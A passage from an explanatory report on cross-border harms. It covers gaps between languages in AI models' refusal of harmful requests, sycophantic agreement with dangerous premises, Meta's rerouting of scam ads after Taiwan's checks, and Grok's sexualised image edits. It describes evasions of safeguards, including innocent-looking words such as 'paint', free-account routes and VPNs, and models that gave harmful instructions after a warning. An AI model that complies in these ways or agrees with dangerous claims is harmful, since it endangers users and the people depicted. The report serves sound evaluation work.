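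| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Gap | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 | 46.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 22.3 | 46.3 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 30.6 | 35.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 19.8 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
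| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 42.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 | 8.4 |

The two closed models at the top have small gaps, and the open-weight models below them have gaps of 19 to 44 points. Google's models show the pattern most clearly because they come from one company. The gap is 5 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 19 for the open-weight Gemma 4 31B and 36 for the much smaller Gemma 4 E4B. These scores cover harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so a model also loses points for failing to help with a harmless request.

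The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, may have favoured the top scorer, GPT-5.6 Luna, because both are OpenAI models. Azime and colleagues had people check a sample of the judge's ratings. A bias towards OpenAI's models would not explain the low scores of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B or the gaps between Google's models.

AfriqueQwen3.5 9B is a Chinese open-weight model that researchers adapted to African languages. It writes those languages about as well as the larger Gemma 4 31B but handles safety less well in them. It was still the best of the open-weight models at the simpler task of recognising whether a request is harmful, scoring 90.6 percent. Aziz and colleagues likewise found inside the smaller models that recognising harm and responding well to it are separate skills.

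### Agreement with dangerous premises

Refusal tests measure whether a model declines to provide something it should not. They don't detect the harm a model does by agreeing with a user who requests nothing forbidden, for instance one who writes that an experienced driver can safely drive home after several drinks. Shah, Singh and colleagues (*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, 2026) measured this kind of agreement in six open-weight models, in 38 languages and on 33 topics from entertainment to illegal activities.

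The researchers did not let the models write freely, because poor grammar would have been hard to tell from bad advice. Instead they prepared two replies to each message, one agreeing and one disagreeing or declining, and calculated which of them the model considered more likely. For a reply y of N tokens, the fragments in which models process text, the score is:

S(x, y) = (1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

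This is the average log-probability of each token, given the message x and the tokens before it. The agreement rate is the share of messages for which the agreeing reply scored higher.

| Model | High-resource (19 languages) | Low-resource (14) | Almost no training data (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
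| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model agreed more often in the third group of languages, which includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The increase was about as large on dangerous topics as on neutral ones. Shah and colleagues link it to the way models split words into tokens. A vocabulary built mainly for English breaks a Khmer word into many tokens, and in some of the models, languages with more tokens per word tended to have higher agreement rates. They call this causal evidence, but it is a correlation, and these languages usually also have little training data, which could also explain the increase.

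The rates probably overstate how often models side with the user. A model that understood nothing would choose between the two replies roughly at random and agree about half the time. Four of the six rates in the last column are between 45 and 58 percent, so some of the increase may come from confusion. Random choice cannot explain the rates above 70 percent that several models reached on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, but the fixed wording of the replies might.

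Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, complied with harmful requests slightly less often in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, than in the high-resource group. But its compliance rate rose more than any other model's in the languages its developers had not covered. Developers can evidently close the gap for the languages they work on, which helps countries that have their own developers or a market large enough to attract others.

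Models can also give dangerous advice when the user hasn't pushed them to agree. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-OSS 20B, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A test made by translating American requests would probably not include those products.

### Tests by safety institutes and laboratories

Governments have started to test whether AI models refuse harmful requests equally across languages. In 2025, AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results.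 The full test had 699 requests per language, some of them harmless, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override the model's instructions.

Human reviewers judged an answer acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. One model gave acceptable answers more than 80 percent of the time, and the other more than 60 percent. For both models, every language came within about 10 to 15 percent of English, and well-resourced languages such as Mandarin and Japanese also had a gap. The models did worst on attempts to override their instructions and best on intellectual property. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, they sometimes gave a warning followed by some of the harmful instructions, which a quick check for refusals could miss.

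The choice of model could matter more than the choice of language. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili. Vij and colleagues do not say which model did better, so a Kenyan ministry could not use the result to choose between them.

The institutes mainly wanted to work out how to test, and their results are only indicative. They ran most tests once, few people checked each language, and both models date from 2024. Automated judging was a particular weakness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, noted in its issue brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that the automated judge differed most from human reviewers in Japanese and Telugu. Most of the larger tests described here depend on automated judges.

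Countries also differ in their capacity to test models. Singapore built the tools and ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform. Kenyan staff rated the Kiswahili answers, wrote the analysis of them and were credited as co-authors. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that Kenya had not chosen the models or the measures, and had no documented right to repeat the test. Lemofouet and colleagues also found fewer safety tests for African languages than for the languages of other multilingual regions.

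Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's own tests of the models, states that output quality varies by language. Its section on multilingual performance lists two tests of knowledge and reasoning across languages, GMMLU and MILU, the second of which covers Indian languages. High scores on such tests are no evidence that a model refuses harmful requests equally across languages, because it can know a language well enough to answer a harmful question in it without having learned to refuse.

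### What the language gap means for countries

By 2026 the gap in refusals between languages had largely moved from the leading closed models to smaller and open-weight ones. Whether Kiswahili speakers get the same protection as English speakers now depends mostly on which model they use. But Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, still had a small gap on MultiJail. Four of the five large open-weight models had no gap on MultiJail, but they complied with plain requests more often in Korean than in English.

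This bears on whether smaller markets get less protection, but a user's language is only a rough guide to their country. A Kenyan who writes to a chatbot in English gets the refusals it gives in English, and a Quechua speaker in Lima can usually switch to Spanish. People who speak only a low-resource language and use a small model are the most exposed. Shah and colleagues argue that people with poor internet connections or cheap hardware will in practice use models of this size. That is plausible, but they give no figures on use, and many people in poorer countries may rely on free versions of closed chatbots instead.

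Local companies that build on open-weight models may weaken the models' refusals by accident. Lemofouet and colleagues cite research in which training a model on a new language did this even when the training data was harmless. Teaching a model Twi could therefore make it less safe, and the developer would not notice without a safety test in Twi. One remedy takes fairly little computing power. Azime and colleagues trained a classifier of 270 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that recognised harmful requests in African languages about as well as models up to 30 times larger. A company can run such a classifier in front of a chatbot without changing the chatbot.

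None of these studies shows misuse moving to less protected countries, because they measure how models respond to researchers, not what offenders do. An offender who escaped account monitoring by switching from a closed model to an open-weight one would be changing methods rather than countries. Victims may also live in a different country from the offender, so weak refusals in a model popular in one country can harm people in another.

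## Taiwan's advertiser checks and the scam ads that moved abroad

The clearest evidence that misuse moves between countries comes from Taiwan. When Taiwan's government made Meta check its advertisers' identities, Meta's staff tracked what happened to the ads that could no longer run there. Meta did not publish the results, but Reuters described them on 31 December 2025 in a report on internal documents from the previous four years. The Pulitzer Prizes honoured Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham for coverage that included this report.

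### From financial ads to all ads

In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan passed a law ordering social media platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Regulators told Meta privately that it also had to respond to reports of fraud within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but the government was not satisfied with how it handled the problem in the following months. In 2024 the regulators extended the verification requirement to all advertisers and told Meta it would have to pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran.

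Meta's staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper. Their other figures make this easy to believe. About 18 percent of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke at least one of its rules against false advertising or the sale of banned products, so its total advertising revenue there was about $1.9 billion a year. At $180,000 per ad, fines for 1,900 ads would equal a year's revenue from all the rule-breaking ads, and fines for about 10,600 would equal a year's revenue from all of Meta's advertising in Taiwan. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

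The threat probably worked because the fine applied to each ad. Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, such as those impersonating a public figure or a brand. Staff wrote in November 2024 that this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. A fine per ad is harder to budget for than one settlement because it rises with every scam the company lets through.

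Taiwan has collected little money this way. It fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations in 2025, or nearly $150,000 each. Opposition legislators consider the government too lenient, according to 三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. They said in September 2026 that fines averaged only NT$31,000 (about US$1,000) per case, although the law allows up to NT$100 million, and that 90 percent of Taiwan's scam ads came from Meta's platforms. Their average is presumably lower because it covers far more cases than the four from 2025. Fines can also be low because the threat of them works, so the totals alone don't show whether the government is lenient.

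### How a blocked ad reaches other countries

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram sets a budget and chooses the countries where the ad may run. Meta's delivery software then enters the ad in auctions for space on users' screens and allocates the budget. Scammers often choose several countries. If one of them requires an identity check that the advertiser has not passed, the software stops showing the ad there and spends the same budget on users in the remaining countries, who see the ad more often. This happens automatically, even if the scammer does not notice the block.

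Suppose a scammer spends $1,000 a day, split equally among Taiwan and three other countries, and that a thousand views cost $5 in Taiwan and $2 elsewhere. The $250 spent in Taiwan bought 50,000 views before the block, and buys 125,000 in the other three countries after it. Meta loses no revenue and more people see the scam, although each victim may have less money to lose. In practice, the extra spending would push up prices in the remaining countries, and the software might not spend all of it.

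In a March 2025 document quoted by Reuters, Meta staff wrote that their experiments showed revenue from ads blocked in Taiwan "was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that "This would go for harm as well". Another analysis concluded that rule-breaking advertisers who needed to verify in only one country "will shift their harm to other countries". Staff wrote that unless Meta enforced verification globally, it would be moving scams more than fighting them. They included the finding in briefing notes for Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and warned that regulators in the countries receiving the ads were likely to crack down too. Andy Stone, the Meta spokesperson, said it was not possible to determine whether Zuckerberg had received the notes.

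These experiments are strong evidence of displacement because the rule changed in one place at a known time, and the staff tracking the ads could see every country where they ran. But the staff measured revenue and seem to have inferred the harm. A scam ad in Chinese would deceive few people in Brazil, so ad spending that moved there may cause less harm than it did in Taiwan. It could cause more in Hong Kong, which uses the same traditional characters and has no general verification rule.

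The rerouted ads also went to countries the scammers had already selected. The experiments therefore show that people in those countries saw more of the scams already aimed at them, not that scammers moved into new markets. An ad aimed only at Taiwan won't run elsewhere unless the scammer changes its target countries, and the documents don't show how often that happened.

Reuters reported that Meta recouped much of the lost revenue, but did not report what share of the scam ads that disappeared from Taiwan reappeared elsewhere. Without that figure, nobody outside Meta can calculate a displacement quotient or tell whether scam ads decreased worldwide.

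Outsiders could not easily work out the number from other countries' figures. If Taiwan's $342 million of rule-breaking ads fell by 29 percent, the largest fall that Meta measured for scam ads, about $100 million a year in ads would be displaced from Taiwan. Meta had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about $16 billion worldwide in 2024. Even if all of the $100 million moved abroad, it would add only about 0.6 percent to that total. Stone called the $16 billion projection "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but even a total half as large would not make the change much easier to see.

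### Why one figure is 29 percent and another is 96

Meta's tests found that verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29 percent. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that, over about a year, investment scam ads fell by 96 percent and ads that impersonate someone fell by 94 percent. Both sets of figures can be right because the ministry's cover only two kinds of scam ad. If those two kinds had made up 30 percent of all scam ads, a 95 percent fall in them alone would have reduced the total by 28.5 percent.

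The figures also measure different things. Meta tested the immediate effect of verification alone, while the ministry reported the result of a whole campaign, which also included an AI system that scans ads on Meta's platform, a website where citizens report fraud, and partnerships with companies to detect scams. The 29 percent figure is therefore the better guide to what another country could expect from identity checks alone, and the ministry's figures are a better guide to what a determined government can do about the ads it cares about most. Both results are good for people in Taiwan, but neither measures the effect on people elsewhere.

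Verification has only a modest effect partly because many bad advertisers pass it. Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who submitted their details. If that refers to the total amount, the verified group still produced a third of it. Verification makes it harder for a banned scammer to return under a new name, but this helps only if the platform bans scammers in the first place. According to Horwitz and Tham, Meta's systems had to flag a small advertiser for financial fraud at least eight times before blocking it, and some large advertisers collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

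Meta's rules also had gaps. When Singapore's police gave the company 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, its staff found that only 23 percent broke the rules. The rest included offers of 80 percent off a designer brand and ads for fake concert tickets, which staff said broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Verification would have removed those ads only if the advertisers were afraid to give their names.

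Scammers were still trying to advertise in Taiwan in 2026, after Meta had begun to verify advertisers. 蘇 (2026), in *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告*, reported that Meta removed more than 3.1 million scam ads there between January and mid-July, about 16,000 a day, and disabled more than 40,000 advertising accounts. The number of ads removed does not show how many people saw, because Meta may have caught most of them first. It also rises when Meta looks harder, and Meta added closer reviews of high-risk advertisers in the first half of the year.

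The government's reporting website had meanwhile received more than a million reports, and officials had used them to take down over 500,000 fraudulent messages, according to CNA's *數發部網路詐騙通報破百萬 下架成本降至每件111元* (2026). Each removal cost about NT$111 (less than US$4). People in Taiwan still lost NT$164.3 billion, or roughly US$5 billion, to fraud over two years, according to official figures the legislators cited. That total presumably includes scams that began with a phone call or a private message, which advertiser checks cannot stop.

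### What it would cost to check everyone

If Meta verified advertisers everywhere, its software would have no unprotected country to reroute the ads to. Meta estimated that it could do this in under six weeks per country, so the obstacle was money. Staff put the cost at roughly $2 billion, plus the loss of up to 4.8 percent of revenue, from advertisers who would not or could not verify. When Meta asked a firm that checks advertisers for Google about its prices, the firm quoted at least $20 per advertiser. At that rate, $2 billion would pay for as many as 100 million checks. Stone said that Meta turned the firm down because its process took too long, regardless of cost.

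The 4.8 percent also implies a limit on how much universal verification could achieve. Meta had projected that 10.1 percent of its 2024 revenue would come from scams and banned goods. Even if every dollar lost to verification had come from such ads, more than half of that revenue would have remained. Some of the lost money would also have come from honest businesses that failed to upload a document. Meta's own numbers therefore support Stone's claim that verification is no "silver bullet".

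Meta was willing to give up far less than 4.8 percent. According to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions that cost more than 0.15 percent of revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta also sells verification as part of a business subscription that costs up to $349.99 a month, and managers feared that free checks for everyone would reduce that income.

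According to other documents, executives presented Zuckerberg in October 2024 with a plan to concentrate on countries where Meta feared regulators would act soon, instead of cracking down quickly everywhere. Meta then set targets to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025 and 6 percent by the end of 2026. It could meet these worldwide targets mostly by cutting such revenue in the countries with the most active regulators, which could leave other markets less protected. Stone denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced.

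Meta considered voluntarily verifying all advertisers. Staff argued in November 2024 that announcing the goal early would let the company set its own timetable and definition of verification. They planned an announcement for the first half of 2025, postponed it, and then cancelled it because the leadership had changed its mind. Meta might reconsider if governments made platforms pay for scams. It estimated that rules making it liable for its users' losses in Europe and Britain could cost up to $9.3 billion, nearly as much as the $2 billion expense and first year's lost revenue from verifying all advertisers combined.

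Google, by contrast, announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all advertisers, and in 2025 it said it had verified more than 90 percent of them. Because the programme is global, an advertiser who fails the check in one country can't simply continue in another. Meta's staff thought Google's approach was changing what regulators expected. In an April 2025 review of online communities where fraudsters discuss their work, they concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. They did not record why, and identity checks are only one possible reason, since search ads also reach people differently from ads in a social feed.

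Scammers can leave a strict platform for a competitor, just as they can leave a strict country for another. *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026) describes a campaign by Check My Ads, an American non-profit, for a standard identity check on all platforms. The group argues that scam advertisers now move between platforms because each has its own rules. That is plausible, but the announcement gives no measurements of such movement.

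### Enforcement against advertisers in China

Enforcement aimed at the advertiser protects viewers in every country at once. Meta estimated that about a quarter of its ads for scams and banned products came from China, where the government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets companies advertise on them abroad. Chinese advertisers spent more than $18 billion on Meta's platforms in 2024. Meta set up a special team, and in the second half of that year it cut banned ads' share of this revenue from 19 percent to 9 percent.

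Meta then asked the team to pause its work after what a document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back at about 16 percent. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

At 2024 spending levels, the difference between 19 and 9 percent is about $1.8 billion a year, over five times the amount spent on all rule-breaking ads in Taiwan. A campaign against ads from one source country may therefore have done far more worldwide than any single country's checks on incoming ads, without pushing ads to other countries as Taiwan's checks did. But scammers could still switch accounts. In May 2025, staff who proposed closing some of the worst Chinese advertising accounts expected this, and wrote that "it's likely the revenue will return".

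Meta has had similar help from Singapore. In September 2026 the company said that it had acted against 3.7 million scammers' accounts with help from the country's police, according to Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026). Many of the people those accounts could have cheated presumably live outside Singapore, which would make this a diffusion of benefits.

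### Japan, Hong Kong and the playbook

Japan never made advertiser verification compulsory after Meta cleaned up the results of Ad Library searches that the company believed regulators were running. In the last four days of that effort, Meta staff found no scam ads when they copied those searches. A prominent lawmaker, Fumiaki Kobayashi, told a local outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Meta then added the search cleanup to a "general global playbook", which it used in the US, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand, Reuters reported.

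Meta's playbook begins a year before it expects a rule, when it offers regulators a voluntary scheme and asks for time to let it work. After six months, it makes "new and risky" advertisers verify. If the regulator still insists on checking everyone, Meta asks for an extension. Meta got further in Hong Kong because the voluntary charter its staff helped to draft contained no new commitments, as one of its lobbyists told colleagues. Google signed the same charter and said it did so voluntarily, to benefit customers.

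The playbook also makes Meta's public Ad Library less reliable as evidence. The library is one of the few places where outsiders can compare scam ads between countries. Staff compiled "a vast keyword list by country" of terms that regulators might search for. They also made the library show only active ads by default, and had Meta's systems recheck any ad that a search brought up. Deleting those ads does protect users, as Stone argued. But a researcher who searched the library for evidence that Taiwan's scams had moved to Thailand might find few, because Meta had already removed the ads that such searches would bring up.

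By the end of 2025 the result was a patchwork of checks:

| Place | Who had to verify | Origin of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan and Singapore | All advertisers | Legal requirement |
| Thailand | Advertisers that met Meta's risk criteria | Meta's response to local guidelines, from October 2025 |
| India | Advertisers of securities and investments | Meta's rules for India, from mid-2025 |
| US | Political advertisers | Meta's own policy, from 2018 |
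| Japan | No general requirement | Government did not impose one |
| Hong Kong | No general requirement | Voluntary charter |

Under Meta's rules for Thailand, selected advertisers had up to seven days to verify who pays for their ads and who benefits from them (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*). Those who failed could no longer deliver ads to users in Thailand. The penalty did not extend to other countries, so the software could reroute their budgets as it had in the Taiwanese case.

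India's check has a different weakness, because it covers only securities and investment ads. Meta (2025) announced that it would begin enforcing the check on 28 July 2025 at the earliest. Horwitz's test ad, which promised 10 percent a week, still reached Indian users that November. Meta's software may not have recognised it as an investment ad, since it offered no particular security, or the check may not yet have applied to the accounts Horwitz rented. In Taiwan and Singapore, every advertiser has to verify, so a scammer gains nothing by disguising the type of ad. Horwitz's rented accounts could not target either place.

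### AI-made ads and Meta's own AI tools

Generative AI makes scam ads cheaper to produce and identity checks easier to fool. Rob Leathern, who once led Meta's business integrity work, told Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, that it had become far easier to create something that looks plausible. Consultants Meta hired to study its Chinese business found that fraudsters also used AI to generate fake documents in case the company tried to verify who they were. If such forgeries improve, the same check may later achieve less than the 29 percent Meta measured. Singapore has said it will require facial recognition for some checks to prevent scammers from impersonating public figures.

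AI could also make rerouted ads more harmful. A scam ad written for Taiwan has the wrong language and faces for Brazil, which should limit the damage when the software moves its budget there. But when Meta's Advantage+ feature offered Horwitz AI-made versions of the test ad, it varied the ethnicity of the people shown and suggested approving every version so that the platform could test which worked best. In May 2025, Zuckerberg predicted that such tools would produce 4,000 versions of an ad. If a scammer accepted such an offer, Meta's systems could both find the new audience and adapt the ad to it. No document that Reuters described shows this happening with the Taiwanese ads.

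Most people who use Meta's AI tools for making ads are not scammers. Zuckerberg said in July 2026 that 9 million small businesses used at least one of them, PPC Land reported. *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026) describes terms that make advertisers solely responsible for changes that Meta's AI makes to their ads. In November the company paused updated business and ad terms due on the 20th, according to *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026). Whichever terms apply, making the advertiser solely responsible gives victims little protection if the platform doesn't know who the advertiser is.

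Meta also uses AI against scams, examining an ad's text, images and context together to find fake celebrities and copies of real companies' websites. Meta (2026) said that it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them. That percentage excludes scam ads that Meta never removed. ISD's *Grandma got her gun* (2026) reported in October that ads for fake concealed-carry permits, often using AI-generated material and aimed at older people and veterans, were reaching millions of people on Meta's platforms. The targets were Americans, who live in Meta's home market but have less protection from unverified advertisers than people in Taiwan.

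### New targets and an EU case in 2026

In March 2026 Meta promised that verified advertisers would bring in 90 percent of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70 percent. The figure was 55 percent in 2024. The rest would come from low-risk businesses "like your local ice cream shop". But Meta's revenue topped $200 billion in 2025, so the remaining tenth would be worth about $20 billion a year, more than the company once projected from scams and banned goods. Whether the promise closes the gap depends on how well Meta can identify scammers posing as low-risk businesses.

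A target based on revenue is also a poor measure of how many advertisers are verified. In November 2026 Sezen Yeşil, Meta's public policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, said that 50 percent of the company's advertisers were verified and that the goal was 90 percent, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). Small advertisers can make up half the total while spending little, and a scammer who keeps opening new accounts looks like a series of small advertisers. Meta still decides who must verify partly by where their ads will appear, so protection depends on the viewer's country.

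The strongest pressure now comes from the EU. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam ads. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive ads that people in the EU saw billions of times. The Commission objected in particular that Meta had not properly assessed ads that use AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures to suggest falsely that those figures have profited from an investment. It also criticised Meta's weak detection of fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk. It suggested remedies including advertiser verification, better training for human reviewers, and sharing warnings with banks.

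Meta said it "firmly" rejected the findings and had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year, AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reported. The company can still argue its case before the Commission decides. A fine could reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover, or more than $12 billion on 2025 revenue. That exceeds Meta's estimate of the first-year cost of universal verification, but regulators rarely impose the maximum. Three users who say they lost money to crypto scams advertised on Meta's platforms are also suing the company in the US, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026).

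If Meta responds to the EU by stopping unverified advertisers from reaching people in the 27 member states but not elsewhere, its software will have far more ad money to redirect than it did from Taiwan, and fewer countries to send it to. Countries such as Brazil and India would then probably see more scam ads unless Meta extended the checks to them. The EU has about 20 times as many people as Taiwan, so this time the increase might be large enough for outsiders to measure.

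## Grok's image limits, set by country

In January 2026 the social media platform X introduced a limit on image requests to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which belongs to the same group as X. The limit depends on where the person requesting an image appears to be, whereas Meta's identity checks in Taiwan depend on where the person seeing an ad lives. X announced the limit after users had spent more than two weeks getting Grok to undress real women, and some children, in photographs.

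People can use Grok in a chat window inside X, through the @Grok account, or through xAI's own app and website, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The @Grok account replies publicly when tagged under a post, so everyone reading the thread can see its images. Images from the chat window, app and website stay private unless the user shares them.

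The @Grok account could edit photos from about April 2025. In July 2025 xAI introduced Grok Imagine, an image model that was better at keeping a face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures across X, including those posted by other people. Demand surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. The companies told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". But the non-profit research group AI Forensics concluded in *Grok Unleashed Updated* that simple, direct requests were enough.

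### How many images Grok made

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images that the @Grok account posted between 31 December and 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. The New York Times reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

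The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that Musk had sued over earlier research on X, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995, or 65 percent, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to the roughly 4.6 million images from that period gives about three million sexualised images. The CCDH figure is higher partly because it includes men and children.

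The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to an estimate of more than 23,000. Because 101 is a small number, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. On 15 January, 29 percent of these images were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Neither total measures how many of the people shown had consented. Some users edited pictures of themselves, and some images probably showed invented people. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) looked for intimate images made without consent and found them in about 3 percent of 50,000 conversations in which users asked Grok for images. The samples and definitions differ, so this does not refute the higher figures. Even 3 percent of 4.4 million images would be about 130,000 in nine days. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes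 (realistic fakes of real people) hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

Most of the people in the images had probably not asked Grok for anything. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first AI Forensics report, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok in the last week of December. Of the replies among them, 97.5 percent came from someone other than the original poster. The posts included all kinds of requests, not only for images, but they show how easily a stranger could bring Grok into someone else's thread. In the report's separate sample of 20,000 images, only 6 percent showed recognisable public figures.

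### Three limits in one week

Until January, Grok's safeguards seem to have been weak for everyone. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, for a service with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. The company introduced formal differences between countries in its response.

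On 8 January X restricted image generation through the @Grok account to paying subscribers. The company said this would hold people who abused the account accountable, presumably because a payment is easier to trace than a free account. The number of images fell sharply, and subscribers' share of them rose from 22 percent to nearly all. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) called the limit "a blunt instrument" that anyone could get around with a month's subscription. TechSpot reported that free users could still edit pictures on X's desktop site, or by long-pressing an image in the app.

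On 14 January X announced two more limits. The first stops the @Grok account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and it applies in every country, including to paying users. The second is a geoblock on generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing. It applies only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the announcement quoted by Kapoor (2026) in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* also describes the editing rule as worldwide and the generation rule as national.

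| Limit, as X announced it | Where it applies | What people could still do in mid-January |
|---|---|---|
| Only paying users can make images through @Grok | Worldwide | Free users could edit photos with the button on X or on Grok's own app and website |
| @Grok will not edit real people into revealing clothing | Worldwide | Users could get milder edits through @Grok, such as leotards, and more explicit images on Grok's app and website |
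| @Grok and the chat window in X will not generate real people in revealing clothing | Only where it is illegal | Users in other countries could request such images, and Grok's app and website were outside the announced limit |

Editing starts from a photograph, so it can target anyone with a picture online. To generate an image of a real person from a written description alone, the model must have learned what they look like, which is likely only for well-known people. In a country without the geoblock, the worldwide rule should therefore protect a schoolteacher more than an actress or a politician. The line between editing and generating is blurry, though, because a user can upload a photo and ask for a new picture of the same person.

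These limits also took time to work, if they worked at all. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported on 15 January that the Associated Press could still use the editing tool with a free account, through the button on X and on Grok's website and app. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had extended the @Grok safeguards to the chat window, the app and the website on 14 January. But AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the app and website could still produce far more explicit images than X, and on 22 January Conger and colleagues reported that people could still make sexual content there in private. By June, xAI had told Canada that it had stopped non-paying users from making images in the app's Imagine tab and improved its detection of requests to remove clothing.

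### The user's country and the victim's country

The geoblock depends on the user's location, not that of the person in the picture. If a British woman is famous enough for Grok to depict from a description, the geoblock stops people in Britain from requesting a picture of her in underwear. A user in a country without the geoblock can still request one and post it on X, where people in Britain can see it.

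How much a national geoblock protects someone depends on where the people who might abuse their image live. Suppose that 90 percent of the requests for sexualised images of a student come from classmates and neighbours in the same country, but only 10 percent of the requests for such images of a prime minister come from the prime minister's own country. A perfect national geoblock would stop most of the requests targeting the student but few of those targeting the prime minister. Grok depicted Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini, and a geoblock in Sweden could have prevented this only if the user was there.

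When the victim is an ordinary person, the offender is probably often nearby. In a lawsuit that three teenagers brought in Tennessee, abusers had used school yearbook and homecoming photos of one of them. Local offenders are one reason it matters that some countries have no geoblock. The British geoblock doesn't help a woman in such a country if the man requesting images of her lives in her own town. People may also be able to get around a geoblock by appearing to be in another country, for instance by using a virtual private network (VPN).

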